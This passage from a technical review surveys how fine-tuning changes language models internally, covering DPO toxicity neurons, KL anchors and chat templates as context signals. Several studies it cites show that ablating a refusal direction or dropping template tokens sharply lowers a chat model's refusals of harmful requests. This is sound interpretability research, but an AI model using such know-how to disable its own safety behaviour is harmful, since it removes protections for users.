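| Negation, Gemma 3 12B | up to 45%, at layer 12 | 100% from layer 20 of 48 |

OLMo 2 is a poor example of a changed readout here. Its base model's upper layers could use the new statement states without any adjustment, so fine-tuning had mostly improved what those layers received. The result was similar when the question came after the statement, so the model had learned to encode the negation before the question specified the task. Gemma 3 4B shows that a small share can be misleading. Its tuned statement states did little for the base model, but inserting the base model's statement states into the tuned model at layer 11 cut $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. The improvement therefore required the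 new statement states, but they were not sufficient. The Gemma results are less certain because the Gemma base models assigned only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to the two answer words.

### Training a readout on purpose

Laubrock suspected that the direction of these changes depends on the training examples. The supervised data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but he found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test his idea, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations from its original training mixture, either alone or with 1,994 added authorship judgments of German news articles. He used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train small additions to them, and ran each condition with three random seeds.

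The added judgments had correct labels, random labels, or stereotyped labels, which marked the more formal texts as "AI" regardless of who wrote them. Another control used the same articles with a question about their topic. The table gives the average $d'$ of the authorship answers.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
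| New news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three sets of texts but pushed them below chance on the fourth, the chats. Probes could still decode authorship in the chats about as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model), and probes trained on either model at the text positions worked almost as well on the other. The model had learned a rule that works for news and applied it to the chats, where the same cues indicate the opposite answer.

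This explanation predicts the answers to individual chats. Laubrock fitted a probe for AI-written news in the base model and applied it to the 300 messages. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and of 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only the words or characters of the same news articles had lower correlations with the models trained on correct labels, at 0.32 and 0.43. The probe's correlation was still 0.63 after he controlled for the word classifier. The new readout seems to use something the base model already represented about news, beyond the vocabulary of the articles.

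The experiment shows that a small set of examples can set the direction of a readout. It does not explain the decline after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it. The official run used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the weights.

A single author did the whole study, on models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and nobody else can rerun the authorship analyses without the private texts. The newspaper segments come from only 14 articles, and he traced the authorship change through the layers in just two models. In the pilot, the larger commercial models ranked the chats at or above chance, so the reversed rankings may weaken with scale. The information the open models misread was also fairly shallow, since a word-frequency classifier separated the texts as well as the probes did.

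### A thin wrapper over an old capability

In the earlier *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe a smaller, more local change. They argue that fine-tuning usually leaves a capability in place and adds a "wrapper" to it, so that a network that computed $f(x)$ before tuning computes $g(f(x))$ afterward, where $g$ is a simple transformation.

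Their main experiment used small transformers that learned to count letters in artificial strings. In one setting, 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting the letter "a" and 0.1% involved counting "b". Fine-tuning then used only "b" examples, and the researchers could arrange the strings so that "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a". A network that already counts "a" can solve the task on those strings by adding 1 to its count. The tuned networks seem to have done this, since they did well only on strings arranged this way.

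Jain and colleagues looked for the wrapper by searching for neurons whose removal would most improve the old task. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of "a" and lowered performance on the new task. A linear probe could still recover the count of "a" from the tuned network. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, probe accuracy dropped in the setting where "b" had been rare, so the higher rate did damage the old computation.

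When the tuned networks were trained on the old task again, they recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if "b" had been common in pretraining. If it had been rare, they needed about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a network that had never learned to count "a". Quick relearning is good evidence that something survived, but the head start was modest when "b" had been rare.

Jain and colleagues ran a somewhat more realistic check on small story-writing models. They used several procedures to fine-tune the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some of the procedures had barely worked, leaving twists in as many as 69% of the stories. The most effective one reduced that to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of retraining, its two runs produced twists in 56% and 44% of the stories, compared with 31% for the model that was learning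 to write them for the first time.

Jain et al. and Laubrock agree that information can survive a large change in behaviour, but they describe different changes. Adding 1 to every count preserves the order of the counts, so the counting wrapper resembles a shift in $b$ more than a change in $w$. A wrapper could also invert a capability. Jain et al. mention negation as a possible example, but the counting experiment doesn't test an inverting wrapper.

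They also often found the wrapper in the latter half of the network, whereas the authorship change depended on early layers. The difference may come from the tasks. A network can add 1 only once it has a count, which favours a late correction. A judgment about a text depends on what the question positions attend to in it, starting in the first layer. Neither result establishes where the readout of a large model usually changes, and the small counting networks, with their engineered coincidence, are a particularly favourable setting for a thin wrapper.

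### Which weights change

Behaviour and activations show the effect of a changed readout but not which weights produced it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, examined the weights directly by subtracting base models from their aligned versions in 14 pairs from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. They distinguish between matrices that read from the residual stream and matrices that write to it. Among the reading matrices, they focus on the query and key matrices, which determine which positions attention heads attend to. The writing matrices produce the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. A readout in the sense used here includes both kinds of matrix.

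For a change $\Delta W$ in a reading matrix, they calculated how much of it lies in the $k = 50$ directions along which the incoming activations vary most, relative to a random change:

$$\text{RSF} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,\Pi\rVert_F^2 \,/\, \lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{k/d},$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto those directions and $d$ is the width of the stream. The average was 2.08 for the query and key matrices. For the writing matrices, they measured how much of the change lies in the 50 directions that the unembedding converts most strongly into token scores. That average was only 1.10, close to the value of 1 for a random change.

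The first number follows from how gradient descent works. If a matrix receives an activation $a$ and the loss sends back a gradient $\delta$, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\,\delta a^{\top}$. Its response to any input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta W\,x = -\eta\,\delta\,(a \cdot x).$$

An input at right angles to $a$ gets the same response as before. Plain gradient descent can therefore change how a matrix responds to a feature only if the feature's direction is active in the fine-tuning data, and strongly active directions tend to receive the largest updates. In a 410-million-parameter model, Ruscio and Thompson found that the raw gradients were concentrated in the strongly active directions, but the optimiser, which rescales each weight's update separately, removed roughly half of that concentration.

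This pattern is not specific to alignment. It also appeared in the last stretch of that model's pretraining, with an RSF of 3.30, and after short runs of ordinary text prediction, SFT and DPO. The tendency is also slight in absolute terms. With a stream of 4,096 numbers, an RSF of 2 means that these 50 directions contain 2.4% of the squared change.

The low figure for the writing matrices is weak evidence against the idea that fine-tuning mainly makes particular output words more or less likely, but the 50 directions capture such effects only partly. When Ruscio and Thompson built directions from the unembedding vectors of chosen words in the small model, about half of each direction's squared length lay outside the span of those 50.

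The pattern also doesn't mean that a readout has to change through the query and key matrices. With equal numbers of trainable parameters, adapters on those matrices alone lowered the loss by 0.205, adapters on the writing matrices alone by 0.244, and adapters on all the matrices by 0.248. Laubrock's hybrids also suggest this, though they exchange whole blocks and so cannot separate reading from writing. In the fine-tuned Apertus model, restoring the base model's attention blocks in the first 8 layers raised $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.17, restoring the MLP blocks raised it to 0.18, and restoring both raised it to 0.59. In OLMo 2, restoring only the MLP blocks in the first 16 layers recovered nearly all of what had been lost.

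## When a feature is suppressed only in some contexts

MLP blocks, which accounted for most of the change in OLMo 2, can switch a feature off for some texts and not others. Each neuron in a block responds strongly only when its input is high enough, so a small shift in that input can turn the neuron off without any change to its own weights. Researchers first described this mechanism in a small model fine-tuned to avoid toxic language. Later work on larger models found that the neurons turned off this way explain only a minor part of the effect.

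### How a small offset silences a neuron

A neuron in an MLP block has two vectors of weights. Its key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream $x$, and its value vector $v_i$ is what it writes to the stream when it responds. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, the block's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. GPT-2 uses a function called GELU, which passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers close to 0.

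Suppose fine-tuning adds the same offset $\delta$ to $x$ on every text but leaves one neuron's key $k$ and value unchanged. For this neuron, $k \cdot \delta = -2.2$.

| Text | Input before | Activation before | Input after | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −1 | −0.16 | −3.2 | 0.00 |
| Weakly related | 2 | 1.95 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Strongly related | 6 | 6.00 | 3.8 | 3.80 |

The neuron nearly stops firing on the weakly related text but keeps 63% of its activation on the strongly related text. Reweighting would have cut its effect by the same proportion on both. For this neuron, the offset is equivalent to a higher threshold, because $(x + \delta) \cdot k$ equals $x \cdot k - 2.2$. A constant offset can therefore suppress a neuron more in some contexts than in others.

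The offset can also be small compared with the stream. If $k$ has length 1, $x$ has length 20, and the neuron's input is 2, then the cosine between $k$ and $x$ is 0.1. An offset of length 2.2 pointing directly away from $k$ silences the neuron, but the cosine between the old and new streams is still 0.994.

### Less toxicity from almost the same weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found an offset of this kind in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They first trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's activations. Then they selected the 128 MLP neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. One of these, neuron 770 in layer 19, makes "garbage", "trash" and swear words more likely.

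To check that such vectors affect the output, they subtracted this neuron's value vector from the last layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxicity score from an automated classifier fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model with DPO. They prepared 24,576 pairs of continuations, each with an ordinary version to prefer and a toxic one to avoid, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208. After "Holy", for example, the model's most likely continuation changed from an expletive to "cow". The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

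The weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, hardly changed, and their cosine similarity to the original weights stayed above 0.99. But those neurons' average activations dropped because the residual stream they received had shifted in a consistent direction.

Lee and colleagues traced the shift to many small changes in earlier value vectors. In the layers just before layer 19, most value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation. Multiplying a value vector's change by a negative activation reverses its direction, so these changes pushed the residual stream in the direction of the shift.

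A rough calculation shows how little each neuron needs to contribute. The 19 MLP blocks before layer 19 contain 77,824 neurons. If each has an activation of −0.1 and its value vector moves by 0.0003 against the offset, together they shift the stream by 2.3, which would silence the neuron in the example. If each movement is spread evenly over the value vector's 1,024 coordinates, each weight changes by less than 0.00001. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spread the change so thinly because DPO penalises departures from the starting model.

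Making the toxic neurons fire again in the tuned model raised its toxicity score back to 0.458, about what it was before tuning.

### Preserved weights, shifted activations

DPO left the stored key and value vectors unchanged but shifted the activations just before the MLP in layer 19, and this shift stopped the neurons from activating. Because this report uses "representation" to mean activations, DPO did change the model's representation of toxicity.

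Some common tests would miss a shift that was the same on every text, with $h_1(x) = h_0(x) + \delta$. The difference between any two texts' representations would be the same in both models, so the direction from the average non-toxic text to the average toxic one would not change. The scores of a probe carried over from the base model would all change by the same amount, leaving its AUC unchanged. A researcher who relied on these measures could conclude that the representation had not changed, and miss the shift because it matters only at the neurons' thresholds.

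How we describe the change again depends on where we divide the network into representation and readout. If we divide it just before the MLP in layer 19, the representation has shifted and the readout is nearly intact. If we divide it just after that MLP, the change looks like context-dependent suppression, because the toxic neurons write less to the residual stream on some texts.

The suppression may not depend on context as much as the mechanism allows. Lee and colleagues measured the toxic neurons on prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, and the neurons' activations fell. To show that the neurons are suppressed only in some contexts, they would also need texts on which the neurons still fire as they did before tuning. The training data may also have made the mechanism unusually tidy. They produced the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to pick out the toxic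 neurons, so the preferred and rejected texts differed along the probe's direction by design.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether silencing the toxic neurons is enough to reduce toxicity. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, then set selected neurons in each untuned model to their average activations after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

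| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons that came to favour toxicity less patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxic direction account for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral, and about 3% or less in Llama and Gemma. The original account is therefore incomplete even for the model it was based on.

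This is consistent with the reversal test. Making a swear-word neuron fire strongly enough may produce swearing regardless of how DPO reduced the swearing. The test shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked mainly by silencing them.

To find the source of the rest of the reduction, Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution along the toxic direction, $m_i(v_i \cdot t)$, where $t$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. This contribution fell in 52% to 58% of the neurons and rose in the others, so the net reduction is a modest difference between large opposing changes. The last column of the table shows the effect of patching only the neurons whose contribution fell. Yang and colleagues report that this matches or exceeds the effect of DPO, although in Llama it reproduces only 85% of the reduction.

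They divide these neurons into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative. In the three larger models, there are really only two. Those models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is

$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x),$$

with a second weight vector $w_i$. Reversing the signs of both $w_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the output unchanged, so a toxic value vector with a positive activation is the same thing as an anti-toxic one with a negative activation. The sizes of the groups fit this. In Llama, these two groups make up 25.4% and 25.5% of the neurons whose contribution fell, and the other two make up 24.4% and 24.6%.

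About half of these neurons in Llama therefore push towards toxicity less than they did before tuning, and the other half push away from it more. Only the first half could be described as suppressed. In GPT-2, which has ordinary MLPs, the four groups do differ. Neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations, the kind Lee and colleagues studied, make up only 6.9% of the total.

The patching result is less informative than it looks, because Yang and colleagues patched only neurons whose contribution had fallen. They acknowledge that leaving out neurons whose contribution had risen probably explains why patching sometimes outperforms DPO. Across all neurons, the change in activation had almost no correlation (0.004 at most) with how closely the value vector matched the toxic direction, so DPO evidently didn't concentrate its changes in the most toxic neurons.

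A second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the tuned models. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons best aligned with the toxic direction and changed each one's activation by 1%, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. Toxicity scores fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, as low as after DPO or lower, though the output matched real text somewhat less closely. Tiny changes across many neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, whether or not DPO works in quite this way.

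Two other studies are consistent with this. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that DPO makes small changes across many tokens and layers, whereas its own method mainly changes deep-layer activations at the toxic tokens. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report restoring 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons. Even that small a share would be about 23,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the 256 that Yang and colleagues found insufficient. Chen and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons matter for helpfulness, but with different activation patterns.

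DPO also affected the larger models outside toxic contexts. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly doubled on Wikipedia articles, from about 7 to 15. Patching the selected neurons did not change perplexity, so reducing toxicity may not require this damage. But because DPO affected Wikipedia text too, it is a poor example of switching off a feature only where it would do harm.

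Using a single toxic direction adds some uncertainty. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for different kinds of toxic language in GPT-2, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards at least one of them and away from at least one other. Whether a neuron counts as toxic can therefore depend on the kind of toxicity.

### Features that begin to fire in new contexts

Fine-tuning can also activate a feature in some contexts where it used to be inactive, raising the factor $m(c)$ from about 0 to about 1. The same mechanism that suppresses a feature can do this. In the earlier example, an offset with $k \cdot \delta = +2.2$ would raise the neuron's activation on the unrelated text from −0.16 to 1.06, again without changing its key or value.

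Galichin and colleagues call such changes feature drift, a term that also covers a feature firing more or less strongly than before. Their evidence comes partly from tokens where the base and chat models' activations diverged. At those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the base-dictionary latents active in either model were active in both. Some of this mismatch may come from latents near their thresholds, which any small change could switch on or off.

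Their causal evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction. Then, using the dictionary trained on the base model, they listed the 64 latents that fired most selectively on harmful requests for each model. Only five latents appeared on both lists.

Galichin and colleagues next approximated the refusal direction for each list, using a weighted sum of the directions of that list's latents. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list lowered the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1. Removing the refusal direction itself had the same effect. With the base model's list, the share fell only to about 0.7. When they added the approximation from the chat model's list to the activations on harmless requests, the chat model refused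 about half of them, compared with under 5% when they added the one from the base model's list.

A dictionary learned entirely from the base model therefore contains directions that can control refusal in the chat model. This is good evidence that refusal relies at least partly on directions that existed before tuning, but it does not rule out new ones. The best approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. Tuning could have created some of the remainder.

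The comparison between the two lists also varies both the model and the prompt. Requests to the chat model ended with its usual formatting tokens, while requests to the base model ended with a plain line break. Some latents may have appeared on only one list because the tokens differed. Running both models on identical text would help test whether the latents on the chat model's list are inactive in the base model.

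Whether a change counts as suppression also depends on which feature the analyst follows. When a chat model refuses a harmful request, the features behind the refusal may be active in a context where they were inactive before tuning. The same change keeps the answer the base model would have given from reaching the output, so an analyst following the features behind that answer would call it suppression.

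### Chat templates as a context signal

A feature can vary with context only if the activations contain a marker of that context. In chat models, the template tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's can serve as this marker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that all stages of post-training format messages with these tokens, and that a prompt ends with the ones that open the model's turn. Behaviour learned in post-training can therefore become tied to these tokens, which most pretraining text lacks.

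A single neuron could combine the template with the content of a request. Let its input be $h + t - 1.5$, where $h$ is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is 1 at a template token and 0 elsewhere. A harmful request in a chat gives 0.5, so the neuron fires. A harmful passage in a news article and a harmless request in a chat both give −0.5, so the neuron doesn't fire. In a transformer, attention can move information about the request to the template tokens that follow it, where an MLP neuron can combine the two signals.

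Minder and colleagues tested how much of chat behaviour passes through the template. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's own as adding the more chat-specific half of the crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-leaning latents did. Much of the change therefore passes through the template positions, though not all of it, since a noticeable gap remained. By the middle layer, these positions also contain information from the user's message, so the result doesn't show that the template tokens trigger the change.

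For safety training, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide supporting evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last template token, a few positions later.

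The informative cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. Their representations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, but by whether the model would refuse at the last template token. The model thus seems to encode harmfulness before the template and the decision to refuse within it.

Zhao and colleagues also steered the models along each direction. They added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests, so the right answer was no. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the models towards answering yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no. The two directions therefore have different effects, but if the refusal direction simply promotes refusal words, it might favour "no" regardless of what the model represents about harm.

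Leaving out the template tokens after the request lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The models still refused most harmful requests, which suggests that the template does not supply the entire signal.

The drop is also hard to interpret because post-training rarely includes prompts without the chat template. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar fall in refusals in two models and attributed it to the unfamiliar format, not necessarily to missing refusal features. It then measured those features directly and found that they were most active on the final template tokens and that their activations dropped sharply without these tokens. This is closer to what a context signal would produce, but the unfamiliar format could also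 have lowered the activations.

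## How the training objective decides which change occurs

In the studies of toxicity and refusal, researchers measured what had changed but could not tell in advance which information the training encouraged the network to keep. Li and colleagues built artificial tasks where they knew this in advance. In these tasks, networks usually kept information that the new objective did not need. The KL anchor mostly determined whether their decisions still depended on that information. This is a training penalty for moving the output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

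### A variable that does not affect the reward

Li and colleagues generated sequences with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol from each. In their main task, the hidden state combines two independent variables with three values each. If the six symbols are labeled A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, the letter matches the first variable, the task variable, 85% of the time, and the number depends on the second, the nuisance variable.

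To predict the next symbol well, a network must track how probable each hidden state is given the sequence so far. These probabilities are the belief state. Li and colleagues trained four-layer transformers until the models predicted almost as well as possible. Linear probes could then recover the belief state from the activations.

The researchers next fine-tuned the networks for 5,000 steps on a decision task. At a query marker, the network chooses one of the six symbols and receives a reward of 1 if the symbol's letter matches the task variable. The number doesn't affect the reward, so A1 and A2 always receive the same reward. The base model still assigns a higher probability to one or the other, depending on its belief about the nuisance variable.

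Part of that belief doesn't affect even the prediction of the next symbol. Under the nuisance variable's first value, 95% of the numbers are 1s, under its second, 95% are 2s, and under its third, both are equally common. A network that is certain of the third value should give 1 and 2 equal probability, and so should a network that is evenly split between the first two. But after a 1 appears, the chance of another 1 is 50% for the first network and about 80% for the second. Li and colleagues call this part of the belief invisible to the next token and measure it separately from the visible part.

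They take three measurements, each as a ratio to the base model.

- $R$ is how well a newly fitted linear probe recovers the nuisance information.
- $U$ is how strongly the decision responds to the nuisance information. To measure it, the researchers compare pairs of sequences that share the same letters but have different numbers, so no probe is involved.
- $A$ is the share of the activations' variance that the nuisance information accounts for.

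| Li and colleagues' term | Pattern | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | $R$ falls | Rewriting, by erasure |
| Rerouted | $R$ stays, $U$ falls | Reweighting, or context-dependent suppression if other outputs still use the information |
| Rescaled | $R$ and $U$ stay, $A$ falls | Rescaling with a compensating readout, possibly with rotation as well |

Rotation has no row of its own because it does not lower $R$, which comes from a refitted probe.

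### What a KL anchor preserves

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the tuned model chooses output $a$ after a given sequence, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ the reference model's probability, and $q(a)$ the expected reward. Anchored reinforcement learning maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

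$$q(a) - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two outputs $a$ and $a'$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(a')} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')} + \frac{q(a) - q(a')}{\beta}.$$

If the two outputs earn the same expected reward, the last term is 0, and the tuned model keeps the reference model's log-odds between them, however weak the penalty is. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the same optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

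Suppose the reference model gives A1 a probability of 0.3, A2 0.1 and the other four symbols 0.6 in total, and only the A symbols are rewarded. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probabilities are 0.62 for A1, 0.21 for A2 and 0.17 for the rest. With $\beta = 0.04$, they are 0.75 for A1 and 0.25 for A2. A1 remains three times as likely as A2 in both cases. If a different sequence of numbers had made A2 three times as likely as A1 in the reference model, the same ratio would hold in the tuned model. The tuned model's decisions must therefore still depend on the nuisance variable, even though the reward does not.

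The trained networks came close to this optimum. Li and colleagues plotted each tuned model's log-odds between equally rewarded symbols against the reference model's, which should give a slope of 1 at the optimum. For $\beta$ of 0.04 or more, the slope was between 0.93 and 1.02. This held for reinforcement learning with an exact gradient, for GRPO (a common method that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt), and for DPO, whose optimum has the same form.

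The anchor constrains outputs, but the network can still change how it encodes the information behind them. At $\beta = 0.04$, the subspace encoding the nuisance information rotated by 20° to 77° in the residual stream. A probe from the base model failed, but a refitted one worked. Exchanging activations within the old subspace transferred 78% to 88% of the nuisance variable's effect on the decision, compared with 94% to 97% for the refitted subspace. Training had therefore rewritten the representation by rotating it, and the later layers had adapted. Li and colleagues, however, classify this case as rescaled.

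*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) suggests that in language models a KL penalty also constrains the internal representations of concepts such as refusal. It finds that, across tuned checkpoints, larger shifts in a concept's direction accompany larger changes in the related behaviour. The two findings may be compatible, since a penalty that keeps the model as a whole closer to its starting point will usually limit drift without guaranteeing that any particular direction stays the same.

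### Supervised fine-tuning at the same reward

Supervised fine-tuning has no reference term. Suppose a demonstrator knows the correct letter $k$ and picks symbol $a$ with probability $p_{\text{demo}}(a \mid k)$. If $b_k$ is the network's belief that the letter is $k$, the optimum is

$$\pi(a) = \sum_k b_k\,p_{\text{demo}}(a \mid k).$$

This formula does not include the base model's preferences. If the demonstrator always writes A1 for A, the ideal tuned model never outputs A2, whatever it encodes about the nuisance variable.

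The table gives Li and colleagues' results for transformers on the main task. The last two rows come from much longer runs with strong weight decay.

| Training | $R$, visible part | $R$, invisible part | $U$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| RL, $\beta = 0.04$, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| RL, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
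| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| SFT, long run with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| RL, $\beta = 0.04$, long run with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The most informative comparison is between RL with $\beta = 1$ and SFT, which earned almost the same reward (0.691 and 0.693). The anchored RL networks kept all of the invisible part ($R$ = 1.00), responded to the nuisance variable as strongly as before ($U$ = 1.00), and gave it somewhat less variance ($A$ = 0.69). After SFT, these values were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.13. The visible part was still almost fully decodable after SFT, at 0.98, so the decision had largely stopped using information that the network still encoded. Wang and colleagues' comparison of SFT with DPO left open whether SFT changed more inside the network only because it changed behaviour more. Matching the reward only partly resolves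 this, because SFT still moved the output probabilities over 20 times as far from the reference model's, measured by KL divergence.

In the same SFT networks, next-token prediction kept 56% of its response to the nuisance variable, while the decision lost most of its response. If training had only lowered one weight shared by every output, both responses should have fallen about equally. The difference is closer to context-dependent suppression.

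The result depends on which of several equally good answers the model is trained on. Li and colleagues' demonstrator ignored the nuisance variable when choosing answers. If the answers had followed the base model's preferences, the SFT objective would not have favored removing those preferences. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides some evidence for this from a small image classifier. Any even digit was a correct label for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When SFT used the correct labels closest to the base model's output distribution, the classifier lost less of an earlier skill than it did with RL.

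### Reinforcement learning without an anchor

With $\beta = 0$, any policy that always chooses the best letter is optimal, and the objective doesn't constrain the number. Li and colleagues had predicted that training would exaggerate the preference the base model had after each sequence. The small transformers began to do this but then settled on one symbol for each letter, largely regardless of the nuisance variable. Under GRPO, the slope against the reference model's log-odds fell to 0.43.

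Shared weights explain the reversal. An update that makes A1 more likely after one sequence also tends to make it more likely after others, so a slight imbalance can grow into a general preference for A1. When the researchers trained only the output weights and left the representation fixed, the networks did not collapse onto one symbol. The symbol that came to dominate depended more on the base model than on chance. In 17 of 18 combinations of base model, letter and training method, all eight repetitions ended with the same symbol.

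GRPO stopped preserving the reference model's preferences somewhere between $\beta = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.003$. Earlier recipes for language models fall on both sides of this threshold, with $\beta$ set to 0.04 or 0.001, and many current ones omit the penalty. Decodability did not change abruptly at the threshold. When anchored and unanchored runs had moved equally far from the reference model in KL divergence, the invisible part was about equally decodable in both, but the unanchored runs had lost more of the reference model's preferences. How much information the network still encodes therefore seems to depend on how far it has moved, while its use of that information depends on the anchor.

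Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL stays close to the base model even without a penalty, because it learns from answers the model already gives with reasonable probability. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that they trained with RL on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with no KL term, lost much less of its earlier ability than one trained with SFT. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, converge to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. Li and colleagues' unanchored networks did not reach this closest policy, but they kept using the nuisance variable more than the SFT networks did, with $U$ at 0.53 to 0.67 instead of 0.15 to 0.22. Together, the studies support the weaker claim that RL tends to stay closer to the base model than SFT does, but not that it finds the closest solution.

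### When information disappears

None of the ordinary runs erased the nuisance information, so Li and colleagues tried training for 50,000 steps with strong weight decay. Under SFT, $R$ for the invisible part fell to 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 at the end. $R$ for the visible part stayed at 0.90, presumably because next-token prediction still depends on it. With an anchor, the invisible part kept 0.64 of its decodability, and adding an ordinary next-token loss raised this to 0.79. These long runs used only one seed each.

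Information that doesn't affect the current reward may still matter for later ones. Suppose the next symbol is 0 when the task and nuisance variables are equal and 1 when they differ. The nuisance variable alone doesn't reveal the task variable, but together with that symbol it does. A transformer can recompute the nuisance variable from earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent network has to keep it in the single state it carries from token to token. On a task that mixed the two variables in this way, Li and colleagues' recurrent networks kept using the nuisance information under every objective. On the main task, SFT reduced their use of the invisible part to about 1% of its original level, although about half of it was still decodable.

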